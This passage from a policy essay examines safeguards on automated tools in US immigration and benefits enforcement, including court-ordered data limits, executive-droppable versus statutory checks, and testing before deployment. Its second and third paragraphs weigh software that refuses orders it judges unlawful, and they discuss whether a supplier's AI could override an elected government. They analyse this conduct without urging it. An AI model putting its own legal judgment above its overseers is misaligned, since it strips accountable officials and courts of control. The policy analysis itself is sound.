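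A simple version could already have prevented a documented failure. CMS sent ICE a Medicaid file that a judge had forbidden it to share, and later sent it again by accident. Even without advanced AI, a transfer program could have compared each record with the court order and blocked those the order covered.

Software that judges for itself whether an order is lawful is much harder to build. ICE's policy of detaining people without bond hearings was an official legal position, hundreds of judges rejected it, and the Supreme Court has yet to rule on it. Software that followed the executive's lawyers would have carried out the policy. If it followed the supplier's view of the law instead, a private company could block an elected government. If it waited for a final ruling, it would be of little use against a deportation that takes hours.

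The agency might also remove the limits. ICE deleted its detention tool's release recommendation by editing the software, and an official with the same access could delete a built-in refusal. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how Congress could be sure that an AI system meets legal requirements and has no hidden way around them. Without some means of inspection, a refusal would work only if the executive chose to leave it in place.

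### Checks the executive can drop

Most of these proposals could take a form that the executive controls or one that it cannot end alone.

| Check | Form the executive can drop | Form it cannot drop alone |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An instruction to USCIS officers | A statute or a court ruling on due process |
| Privacy assessment | A DHS policy of suspending systems | A ban on spending in an appropriations law |
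| Audit | A board inside DHS | GAO audits that Congress requires |
| Public comment | A voluntary request for comments | A court ruling that the design is a rule |
| Benchmarking | An executive order | A statute that requires published results |
| Damages | Voluntary compensation | A right to sue the government |
| Limits on data | An ICE policy against using certain records | A state's refusal to collect or share them |
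| Refusal of unlawful orders | A setting that the agency can edit | A procurement law with outside inspection |

The difference mattered in 2025, when ICE dropped its longstanding policy against using Medicaid data for enforcement. States had to sue to restore part of the protection.

The stronger forms take longer to obtain and change, which is a drawback when a tool is useful. The Treasury's Do Not Pay system stopped, caught or recovered $11.7 billion in fiscal year 2025. If a new system of that size had to wait 170 days for approval, the government could lose more than $5 billion in the meantime. But few tools save close to that much, and Robodebt shows how costly it can be to introduce a method before settling whether it is lawful.

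One compromise is to base the timing of tests on what happens after a tool flags someone. If a flag only leads a caseworker to make a phone call, the agency could introduce the tool quickly and benchmark it while it is in use. A tool that can stop a payment or send officers to a home would have to pass its tests first. Agencies would have an incentive to put their tools in the first group, as DHS did when it decided that ELITE's addresses were not a principal basis for significant action. Congress would therefore have to name the uses that require testing first, instead of letting each agency classify its own.
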